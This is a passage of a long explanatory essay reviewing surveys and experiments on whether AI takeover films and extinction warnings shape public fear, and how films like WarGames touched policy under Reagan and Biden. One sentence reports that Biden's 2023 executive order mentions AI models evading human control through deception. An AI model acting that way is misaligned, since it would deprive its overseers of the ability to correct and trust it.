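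A gap of 5 points between groups of that size could easily be luck, so these four counts are poor evidence that believing the films are realistic goes with expecting a takeover. The paper gives a p-value of 0.005, meaning that such a result would occur by chance about once in 200 times if there were no real link. But the standard test on the four counts gives about 0.19, or roughly once in five. The published value may come from a comparison that also included the many respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed that the portrayals were realistic.

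Other differences were larger. Of the believers who had an opinion, 83 percent were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64 percent of the disbelievers. Believers were also more open to an emotional relationship with an AI (42 percent compared with 15 percent). If trusting the films made people afraid, one would expect believers to be less optimistic. But the optimism could also come first, since people who already expect marvels from AI will find films about marvellous machines realistic. Nader and colleagues didn't adjust for age, sex or education, although young, educated men were more optimistic in general.

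Thirty-five percent of respondents thought the *Terminator* films realistic and 48 percent unrealistic, while 51 percent called *I, Robot* realistic, though it too is about a computer that sends robots to take control of people. In the researchers' focus groups, only one participant found a doomsday like the *Terminator*'s realistic. That person immediately added that an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another was much more likely to destroy everything by accident while optimising some product, a scenario close to Wiener's bottle factory.

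### Following viewers for six months

The most careful study of science-fiction viewing is *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022). It used a nationally representative American panel, questioning 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn.

First they asked what came to mind when people thought about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Thirteen percent mentioned something going badly wrong, but only 56 people, or 3 percent of the whole sample, mentioned the end of the world or a takeover. Eleven percent named a piece of science fiction, and 35 people, under 2 percent, named the Terminator or Skynet. So most Americans did not think first of The Terminator, the film journalists usually mention. However, the question allowed only one short answer, and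 a person who wrote "robots" may have been thinking of the Terminator.

Respondents then said how often they watched science fiction, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Those who watched more were more likely to name a film or programme, but they weren't significantly more likely to describe AI as a danger or as a benefit. People who named a piece of science fiction supported AI about as much as other respondents.

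Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI by averaging answers to three questions, on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, to give a score from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour). They controlled for age, sex, race, income, education, politics, religious attendance, reliance on technology, trust in scientists' authority and total television viewing. In March, each step up the four-step scale of science-fiction viewing was associated with 0.04 points more support. The corresponding figure for the change between March and autumn was 0.02. Neither result was statistically significant. Total television viewing, which Gerbner thought researchers should measure, made no significant difference either.

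The result wasn't significant, but the estimate was fairly precise, so a large negative effect is unlikely. The most negative change in support reasonably consistent with the data is about 0.04 points per step in viewing frequency, or 0.12 points between the rarest and the most frequent viewers, which is very small on a scale of 0 to 4. Following technology news was more clearly linked to growing support, with a difference of about 0.3 points over the same range.

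Although the average association was near zero, Brewer and colleagues found that science-fiction viewing was linked to greater support for AI among people who followed technology news. Among those who followed it nearly every day, the most frequent viewers had a predicted support score of 2.89 and the rarest viewers 2.30. The researchers suggest that favourable news coverage leads fans to take science fiction's friendly machines seriously and its menacing ones less so. Talking about technology seemed to have the opposite effect. Among the most frequent viewers, those who talked about it nearly every day scored 1.77 and those who hardly ever did scored 2.65, perhaps because menacing machines make a better topic of conversation than helpful ones.

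These large gaps apply to unusual people. The paper's coefficients imply that the 1.77 applies to someone who watches science fiction and talks about technology nearly every day but hardly ever follows news about it. Among people who follow the news and talk about it nearly every day, as real enthusiasts tend to, the two effects mostly cancel, and frequent viewers would score only about 0.2 points lower than rare viewers. Together, the three combinations the researchers tested explained less than 1 percent of the differences between people's scores, and the researchers warn against making too much of them.

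The larger limitation is that a score for supporting AI doesn't measure fear. A person can want more research on AI because it might be dangerous. Panel members didn't have to estimate how likely a takeover was.

### Where viewers are keener than other people

For some other technologies, people who watch more science fiction are more enthusiastic, even when the fiction is grim. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist yet, copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable. Frequent viewers supported both more than other people did, even after allowing for age, sex, education, politics and interest in science news. For mind copying, each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with about 0.3 points more support on a scale of 0 to 4. Yet in one well-known television treatment of the idea, from the series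 *Black Mirror*, a man keeps copied minds as imprisoned servants.

For the planets, how immersed people said they felt in the stories accounted for part of the link between viewing and support, as the idea of transportation would predict. Immersion played no detectable part in support for copying minds. A horror story may still make an invention seem possible and interesting, and for some viewers that could outweigh the horror.

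S. Shyam Sundar and two colleagues (2016) found something similar with older adults and robots. They asked 379 people, whose average age was 66, to recall robots from films and other media. Those who recalled more robots were less anxious about them, and those who recalled robots they had felt sorry for had more favourable attitudes. The researchers were interested in robots that might help old people at home, which is very different from a machine takeover.

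Another study did find that frequent viewers of science fiction had more reservations about developments in robotics, but the surveys don't generally support the idea that fear is concentrated among science-fiction fans.

### Other reasons for these results

Someone who has loved gadgets since childhood will probably watch more science fiction and also support more research on AI. That would make the films look more reassuring than they are. Brewer and colleagues removed some of this problem by comparing people who relied on technology and followed news about it to the same degree, but they did not ask respondents how interested they had been before they started watching. Holding news constant can also remove part of the films' effect, since a film seen at the age of twelve may have made someone interested in technology news.

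Anxious people may also avoid stories about killer robots, which could hide any fear the stories cause. Brauner and colleagues cite research linking fear of AI to neuroticism, a general tendency to feel anxious, among both Chinese and German participants, but none of the viewing studies measured neuroticism.

Asking the same people twice helps to settle what came first, because opinions formed in the summer can't have influenced the viewing people reported in March. But most adults had been watching science fiction for decades by then, so their March answers already reflected any effect it had had on them. A change over the next six months can show only further effects.

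Respondents also can't reliably report what influenced them. Nader and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of where their information came from, and they note that their conclusion assumes these accounts were accurate. Someone who got the idea of a rebellious machine from a film at age ten may remember the idea but not the film. Someone else may blame *The Terminator* because that's the usual answer. Asking how often people watch science fiction is also a crude measure, since it counts *WALL-E* the same as *The Matrix*. Random errors of this kind generally make a real link look weaker.

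The hardest problem, which Gerbner pointed out, is that almost everybody has been exposed to these stories. Even people who have never seen a film about AI have probably picked up the plot of *The Terminator* from jokes and headlines. If knowing the plot had raised everyone's fear by the same amount and further viewing added nothing, a survey would find frequent viewers no more afraid than rare ones, even though the film had made everyone more afraid.

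## What experiments show about the effect of stories and images

Surveys alone can't show whether films frighten people or whether frightened people choose different films. To find out, researchers can choose the material and assign it at random, as in survey experiments that give respondents different texts or images. Each group then has roughly the same share of science-fiction fans and nervous people, so any difference between the groups' answers comes from either the material or chance, and there are standard ways to estimate the role of chance. Most of these experiments have used something much smaller than a film, such as a phrase, a picture or a few headlines.

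### A sentence like Hawking's and a picture of Skynet

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment within a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults. Brewer and colleagues also used this survey to study science-fiction viewing. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and about a quarter read nothing else. Another quarter also read that, according to some people, AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A third group read instead that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both sentences. The researchers took the wording from news stories, and "could spell the end of humanity" is close to what Hawking told the BBC in 2014.

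People were also randomly assigned to see one of three sets of pictures or none. The first set showed an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, and the second showed two household robots. The third showed Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. Combining the four texts with the four picture conditions produced 16 groups of about 120 people each.

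Participants then answered Brewer and colleagues' three questions about AI, which give a support score from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour).

| Text | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Hopeful sentence | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Frightening sentence | 2.41 |

Only the gap between the hopeful sentence and the frightening one, 0.18 points, was too large to put down to chance. This gap is small. When someone moves one step on one of the three questions, say from "somewhat support" to "neither support nor oppose", their score changes by a third of a point. A gap of 0.18 is what you would get if 54 out of every 100 people in one group moved one step on one question and nobody else moved.

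Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.92, so the gap between the groups is about a fifth of a standard deviation (the paper gives 0.17). If you picked one reader of each sentence at random, the reader of the hopeful one would be more supportive about 55 times in 100, counting ties as half, compared with 50 if the sentences had no effect.

People who read the frightening sentence scored only 0.09 lower than people who read neither. With groups of nearly 500, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 0.2 to no drop at all. So a sentence very close to Hawking's most famous one had little or no immediate effect on support for AI. But the comparison group may already have been uneasy, because everyone read a definition that described computers as "being able to think for themselves", the phrase that Rethink Priorities suspected of making people imagine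 hostile machines. The sentence like Hawking's could also have frightened people without making them want less research.

The pictures made no significant difference on average, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who got the hopeful sentence with the speaker and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among people who got the frightening sentence with Skynet and Ultron. That gap of 0.48 is more than twice the gap between the sentences, but it does not show that the Terminator more than doubles the effect of a warning.

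But those two are the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.3 even if none of the material had any effect. However, picture and text matched in both groups, which is where some earlier research on other topics would suggest the extremes should be, and the paper's test of the whole pattern found that chance would produce one like it only about once in a hundred times. A picture of the Terminator probably strengthens a warning about extinction somewhat. The experiment gives no sign that the picture would have much effect if it appeared above an article on invoicing software.

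Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge that a single sentence is a weak treatment. In an earlier experiment, Obozintsev gave whole news articles to students at an American university. The articles framed AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, as both, or as neither. Students who read the article with both frames reported stronger positive emotions, but otherwise the frames made no discernible difference to what students felt or thought about AI. When the students answered in their own words, they still mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment.

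### Calling a weapon a killer robot

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their critics say the label uses films to scare the public. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the label does scare people. In May 2013 she had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) gives the results and the questionnaire, which called the weapons "robotic weapons" for half the sample and "lethal robots" for the other half. Another question either described the campaign in dry terms or used its real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

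Across the whole sample, 55 percent opposed the trend towards such weapons and 26 percent favoured it. Carpenter reported in Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, that the wording barely changed the answers to either question. She concluded that people fear killer robots because of the machines themselves, not the name.

Her survey had a margin of error of 3.6 points for the full sample and about 7 points for comparisons between its two halves. The label could therefore have shifted opinion by four or five points without her detecting it. A shift of that size still wouldn't explain why opponents outnumbered supporters two to one.

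Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested the effect of films in an experiment they described in Good Authority, a political science site. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so they had films in mind when they gave their opinions, and half answered it afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on opinions in the sample as a whole.

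The heaviest science-fiction viewers, however, opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and more strongly still if the film questions came first. This is an exception among the viewing surveys, which mostly didn't find that fans were more worried. The difference between fans and other people is only a correlation, since nobody was assigned at random to grow up watching science fiction, and fans may differ from others in many ways. But the order of the questions was random, so the reminder of films may really have hardened the fans' opposition. That would fit Entman's idea that a passing mention works when it matches what the reader already has in mind. Still, fans are a small part of the sample, and researchers who compare enough small groups will eventually find one that seems to react, so it would be worth repeating the experiment.

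Young and Carpenter infer that Americans' dislike of autonomous weapons comes mostly from legitimate fears about the weapons, and note that few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their answers. They have good evidence that the label isn't responsible but much less evidence about the films, because a question about machines that decide whom to kill may remind people of the Terminator under any name. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, wonders in a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian security think tank, whether people would fear such machines at all if James Cameron had never made his films. Changing a word in a questionnaire can't answer that, because respondents to both versions live in a culture that already has those films.

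Public opinion about autonomous weapons can shift. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support rises when people read that the weapons are necessary. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he writes that he and Carpenter agree about what his research shows, though not entirely about survey methods. In another Duck of Minerva post, she complains that all his scenarios favoured the weapons, apart from a neutral baseline. If researchers had instead described weapons that "went haywire, turned on their masters", she writes, he would have objected at once. She is probably right, but this leaves a gap in the evidence, because a scenario of that kind is what one would want to test to learn how takeover stories affect opinion. Nearly all experiments on autonomous weapons have used American respondents, according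 to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a study designed to compare several countries.

### Two experiments with friendly robots

Longer stories have had clearer effects, but those stories were about nice robots. For *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel ran one experiment at the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Austria. Visitors met Telenoid, a puppet-sized robot that passes on the voice, expressions and gestures of a human operator. Robots that look almost human often make people uneasy, an effect known as the "uncanny valley". Before meeting Telenoid, some of the 75 participants read a short science-fiction story about it, some read a factual leaflet about it, and some read nothing.

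The visitors who had read the story found Telenoid significantly less eerie than either of the other groups did. They also thought it more human-like, and Mara and Appel believe this is why it bothered them less. Since the leaflet didn't have the same effect, information alone can't explain the result. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), the operator didn't know what each visitor had read. An operator who knew might have been friendlier to the story's readers.

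EEJournal's *Giving a robot an origin story makes you more likely to trust* prints part of a story about the robot Telenoid, in which nothing goes wrong. Telenoid belongs to a species from "Telvikos" that comes to Earth to help people who live far apart feel close. EEJournal reports that people who read the story were a third more likely to want to take the robot home. A story can evidently make a strange machine more welcome during a museum visit. The experiment didn't include a horror story, though it seems natural to assume that one would have the opposite effect.

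In *Meaning Through Fiction*, published in 2016, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a full-length film, either *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who says he is building a time machine. Both are obscure science fiction films. The researchers excluded six people who had seen or heard of one of them. The same rule would exclude almost everyone from an experiment with *The Terminator*. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

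Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, how clearly they understood what a humanlike robot could do for old people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one. Those who had watched *Robot and Frank* scored a point higher on understanding, and were still 0.97 points ahead in a second questionnaire, on average 16 days later. But they were hardly more willing to use a robot. They scored 0.16 points higher on willingness straight after the film and 0.12 points higher in the second questionnaire, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

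Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film made students more willing to use robots by an indirect route. Their calculation multiplies three numbers:

1. Seeing the film raised understanding by 1.00 point.
2. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.38 points more on how well robots fitted the student's principles.
3. Each extra point on principles went with 0.79 points more willingness to use a robot.

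Multiplying these gives 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79, or about 0.30 points. But only the first number comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations between the students' answers, and someone who already likes the idea of robot carers will naturally say both that such robots fit their principles and that they would use one. The direct comparison between the two audiences is more reliable, and it shows no clear change in willingness.

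The experiment was also too small to show that the film had no effect on attitudes. It would have needed about 540 students per film to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the sentences in the American survey. With about 28 per film, it had that chance only for effects more than four times as large.

The researchers say that a film in which new technology is "a dangerous result of human hubris" might give more negative results. They also mention experiments by Rapp and colleagues, who found that readers use facts from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than facts from a story with an ordinary setting. If the same is true of films, one about a cyborg from 2029 may be less persuasive than the story Green and Brock used, about a murder in a shopping mall. *Robot and Frank* gave students a clearer picture of a robot without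 making them noticeably keener to have one, and a takeover film might similarly help people picture an AI takeover vividly without making them think it likely. This is a guess, but it would fit the surveys in which nearly everyone knows the films and few people put AI at the top of their worries.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics say that warnings about extinction, true or not, take attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The philosopher Huw Price quotes both lines in *Big bang, low bar* to disagree with them. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made the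 same complaint in the headline of a *Scientific American* article: "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype."

One AI scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid stories in books about superintelligence make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean superintelligence poses the greatest risk.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, sets out one version of the objection as two premises: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and if it does, it distracts from the harm that AI does today. The paper questions each premise. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, in which case the alarm didn't cause the investment. More investment also needn't mean that people pay less attention to present harms.

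Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI as a threat to humanity distract the public from its present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Each participant saw one of three sets of five headlines with opening lines, or none. One set was about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

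The headlines about catastrophe did make people take catastrophe more seriously. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely AI was to cause such risks or be capable of causing them. Those who had read these headlines scored 0.28 points higher than the group without headlines in one experiment and 0.25 points higher in another, roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that warnings in the news can raise belief in the danger. But as Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge, the question mixes likelihood with capability, and a person could agree that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe while thinking it very unlikely to do so.

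The same readers did not become consistently less concerned about present harms, as they should have if extinction distracted them. In the February experiment, they thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of 5. The May results were mixed: readers of the catastrophe headlines thought present harms more likely, by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 10, but thought they would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points.

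The drop of 0.42 is the only result that favours the critics. Reading five headlines about the end of humanity might make losing your job to a machine seem less serious. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if you test 69 effects that don't exist, three or four will usually look real by the normal standard. When they adjusted for the number of tests, the drop just missed the cut-off, so it shouldn't settle the question. The repeat in June matters more, because it tested 4,800 people and found a rise of 0.11 points instead. A calculation from the published figures shows that the June result is compatible with a drop of up to about 0.2 points on the 10-point scale, but not with one of 0.42.

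Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the June experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Oddly, they rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as the impact of present harms. Perhaps they were rating how seriously they took each subject rather than comparing extinction with unemployment.

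Hoes announced the result on social media by saying that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, written by someone who takes existential risk seriously, expresses annoyance at the phrase but accepts the finding, noting that any bias Hoes had seemed to be against concern about existential risk.

So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people stop caring about present harms, at least in the short run. The critics could reply that they were mainly worried about policymakers, not newspaper readers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers. A person can worry about two things at once, but if a committee with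 ten days for hearings spends three on extinction, it has seven left for everything else, even if every member is as worried about biased software as before. The alarm might also persuade the committee to hold fifteen days of hearings, in which case the other subjects may gain time.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show which of these happens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, likewise treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To measure those effects, researchers would need to know what legislators and funders would have done without the warnings, and they can't run an experiment that randomly assigns which parliaments hear them.

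### What one more exposure can't show

Almost everyone already knows these stories, and random assignment doesn't fix that problem. The comparison group in the American survey didn't see the Skynet logo, but most of them already knew the story. Seeing the logo might therefore have made little difference even if the films had changed people's minds long before.

An interview study with 60 Hungarian university students suggests that it would be hard to find people whom the stories haven't reached. The researchers describe it in an October 2026 Qubit article, *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni*, on why people find it easier to imagine an AI catastrophe than a good future. Students who had never seen *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* still knew the basic plots from memes and conversation. Most of the students didn't expect the plots to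 come true, though, and used them to think about what might go wrong. Someone who mentions the Terminator in an experiment may therefore just be using the most familiar example.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how effects build up or fade. The longest follow-up was 16 days, in the study of *Robot and Frank*, and the headline and picture experiments measured responses in the same survey that presented the material. Suppose that a frightening headline adds a quarter of a point to someone's belief in the danger, and that half of any effect wears off each week. After a single headline, less than a fiftieth of a point is left a month later. With a new headline every week, the effect climbs towards half a point and stays there while the headlines continue. An experiment that ends after ten minutes would give the same result in both cases. Gerbner would have said that researchers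 should study the steady supply, but survey experiments are badly suited to that.

People's answers may also be only weakly related to what they later do. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article evaluates only the ratings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that try to engage the public with AI policy, argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not led to sustained activism. They say this is because people are reluctant to think about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. They also argue that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, a claim they checked by testing messages.

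## Films and fear in politics and campaigns

At Camp David, their country retreat, at least two American presidents have watched a film about a dangerous computer. Each later signed an order about computers, and writers have credited the film both times. Such influence can't be tested by experiment, but the case for it is fairly good for Ronald Reagan and very weak for Joe Biden.

### Reagan asks a question

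In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games dials into the main computer at NORAD, the North American air-defence command. He starts what he thinks is a game and nearly causes a nuclear war. The idea for the film goes back to Stephen Hawking. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's two writers, recalls seeing a documentary about Hawking and imagining him solving a great problem in physics without being able to tell anyone. Lasker thought such a man would need a brilliant young helper, a character who eventually became the hacker.

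Lasker, whose parents had often had Reagan to dinner, also got the film to him by telephoning Nancy Reagan's office. The president watched it on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, remembers that Mrs Reagan broke the silence at the end by asking whether that could really happen. The president's doctor said it could, because he had made a payphone work with the ring from a drinks can, as the hero does in one scene.

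Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. On the Wednesday, Reagan met his senior officials and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile. He put down his notes, told them the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like this could really happen. Some of the legislators tried not to smile. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." Officials spent the next fifteen months on memos, studies and meetings, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of telecommunications and computers.

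The screening and the question are well attested because a roomful of people witnessed each. The link from the question to the directive is harder to document. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*, Parkes, the film's other writer, learned of that link only when Kaplan interviewed him for the book more than thirty years later.

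### Would Reagan have signed it anyway?

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that once many people could reach a computer from outside, a spy who broke into one part of a network could get into the rest. The chief scientist of the Pentagon's new network, ARPANET, begged to put off dealing with security.

Ware later advised Lasker and Parkes, who worried that a military computer would have no connection to public telephone lines. He told them that officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer who specialises in technology and privacy, points out in MEL Magazine that the Defense Department ignored Ware for years and then heard the same warning from the president, who had seen it in a film.

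Other officials had already been working on communications and computer security, however. SIGCIS's *Computer Security History & the US Government*, a thread on a historians' mailing list, describes a declassified 1976 memorandum in which President Ford ordered better protection for telecommunications. The White House's 1984 directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, replaced an earlier directive, PD-24, and continued programmes begun under it. A retrospective published by RAND dates the Pentagon's criteria for evaluating secure computer systems to 15 August 1983, ten weeks after the screening. That is too little time to write a technical standard, so the work must have started before the screening.

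That same summer, the press also learned that some Milwaukee teenagers had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Even if Reagan had not watched the film that Saturday, somebody would probably have asked Vessey much the same question by the autumn.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had its own reasons to want a directive. Vessey's staff had passed the president's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked at the NSA. Latham supplied the alarming answer and then took charge of drafting the directive. It made the head of the NSA "national manager" for the security of these systems, and made whoever held Latham's post the chairman of a new committee. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page from the privacy group EPIC, quotes a later memorandum in which an NSA official wrote that the agency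 "engineered" the directive. Latham may have been right about the danger, but the president's question was clearly also convenient for people who wanted the NSA to have more power.

Something like NSDD-145 would therefore probably have appeared within a few years without *WarGames*, though the film may have brought it sooner and broadened it. PD-24 had set up groups to protect telecommunications, and NSDD-145 extended this protection to computers, which fits what Reagan had asked about. The released text deals mostly with foreign spies and doesn't mention the film, though one would hardly expect it to.

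Civil libertarians objected to its breadth, which let an intelligence agency supervise civilian computers. Congress, led by Representative Jack Brooks, passed the Computer Security Act of 1987. The law gave responsibility for unclassified, non-military government systems to the Commerce Department's standards agency and left the NSA to provide technical help.

The part of *WarGames* closest to a machine-takeover story had no visible effect on the directive. In the film, the air force puts a computer in charge of launching missiles because too many officers refuse to turn their keys in a test. General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, told the writers that he loved their message about keeping people in the loop, because the Defense Department was always pressing him to take them out to speed things up. But Kaplan thinks Reagan was asking whether someone could break into the country's most sensitive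 computers. At most, the film led to better computer security, since NSDD-145 is about keeping intruders out and its released text contains nothing about how much a computer should decide.

Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons, because Reagan had formed his views long before he saw them. Weinberg does think that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's wish to get rid of the weapons. These claims are compatible, but it is very hard to tell whether a film that reinforces an existing wish has any effect.

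According to Bankston, congressional committees also watched clips of *WarGames* while considering the first federal laws against hacking, which passed in 1984, and someone described the film as a realistic picture of the threat. Congress had by then been looking at computer crime for about ten years, so the film did not produce the laws, but it may have affected which criminal the legislators had in mind. Dishonest employees with valid passwords were a far greater risk than outsiders, though their crimes were less dramatic on screen.

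### Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government and set dozens of tasks for federal agencies. In the Associated Press report *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) described how the order came about. Near the end they mentioned that Biden had relaxed one weekend at Camp David by watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. The film's villain, the Entity, is a sentient AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes.

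The source is Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about." The remark sounds like a joke, and "plenty more" implies that Biden was already worried. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign an executive order" and quoted the same remark as support. Reed had talked about what Biden saw in the film, but hadn't said that Biden did anything because of it.

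The dates also make the film a less likely cause of the executive order. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. Nine days later the White House said in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a fact sheet on promises by seven firms, that the administration was already developing an executive order. Biden might have seen the film before the public did, but in June he had already met civil-society groups in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. His cabinet and his science advisers also each held two meetings on AI before he signed the order.

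Reed told the reporters about likelier influences on the order than the Entity. Biden had seen fake AI pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of somebody's voice into an entire fake conversation. Boak and O'Brien report that such fakes led him to prioritise labelling AI output, and that he wanted to stop scammers from phoning old people in a relative's voice. In this case the demonstrations led to a worry and then to a provision in the order, while nobody has traced a provision to the Entity.

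The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) begins with the harms it is meant to prevent, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security. It later mentions AI models that could evade human control through deception. That category would include the Entity, but also the machines that researchers had been describing for years, and the statement on extinction risk had already come out that May. The order would almost certainly have existed without the film, and there is no good reason to think its text would have been different.

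People probably repeat the story anyway because a president frightened by a Tom Cruise film is more entertaining to talk about than two cabinet meetings, and because anyone who disliked the order could use the anecdote to make it look silly. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### A campaign with a frightening name

Reagan and Biden watched their films for entertainment, but the groups that launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 deliberately chose a frightening image. They want a treaty against autonomous weapons, which diplomats call "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young write in Good Authority that the name was meant to attract public attention to a complex issue. It has at least influenced picture editors, who illustrated news about a possible UN treaty with images of Terminators.

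The name also let opponents accuse the campaign of scaremongering. But in Carpenter and Young's experiment, the phrase made no significant difference to opinion, so about as many people would probably have disliked the weapons under a more neutral name.

The name may still have helped the campaign by attracting readers, even if it didn't change what they thought after reading. Everyone in the experiment had to read the question, whatever it called the weapons, but a campaign first has to get people to read. A survey can't measure how many people would have skipped an article about lethal autonomous weapons systems.

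It is harder to say whether the attention helped. Governments began discussing the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, only a year after the campaign's launch, but ten years after the launch there was still no treaty. The campaign against landmines, which had a plain name and no film monster, got a treaty about five years after it began. The comparison isn't quite fair, because landmines had already maimed great numbers of people, and doctors could describe the injuries. Military powers also had less to lose by giving up mines than they think they would lose by giving up autonomous weapons. Still, the comparison suggests that a famous image is neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban.

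The name has a less obvious drawback too. Skynet is dangerous because it stops obeying its owners, but an autonomous weapon in the campaigners' sense could be dangerous even while obeying perfectly. Suppose an army sends out a drone with orders to attack anyone carrying a rifle, and it kills a farmer out shooting rabbits. The drone did more or less what the army asked, so making it more obedient would not have saved the farmer. But someone who hears "killer robots" and pictures the Terminator may conclude that the problem is decades away, or that it will go away if engineers can keep the machines loyal.

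### The case for ignoring doomsday films

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes restrictions on new technology, argued against such films on the eve of the Academy Awards in 2016. Its *Policymakers, Don’t Take Your Clues from “Techno-pocalypse” Movies* jokingly proposes a special Oscar for the best technological doomsday and nominates *Ex Machina* and *Terminator Genisys*, among others. ITIF worries that films make people afraid of AI, that frightened people want restrictions, and that restrictions slow innovation, for instance by making it harder to win support for research funding.

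ITIF's main example is a senator who brought up *Armageddon*, in which a team tries to blow up an asteroid, at a 2013 hearing on threats from space. Joan Johnson-Freese, a professor at the Naval War College, had to explain on the spot that the country should not respond to an asteroid that way. This is a good example of a film giving a politician a bad idea, but ITIF doesn't claim that the idea led to any policy, nor does it name any restriction on AI that a film brought about. As evidence of the public's fear, ITIF cites a survey in which 22 percent of American adults were afraid of AI, more than were afraid of death. The survey doesn't show where that fear came from, and surveys of science-fiction viewers mostly don't suggest that films caused it.

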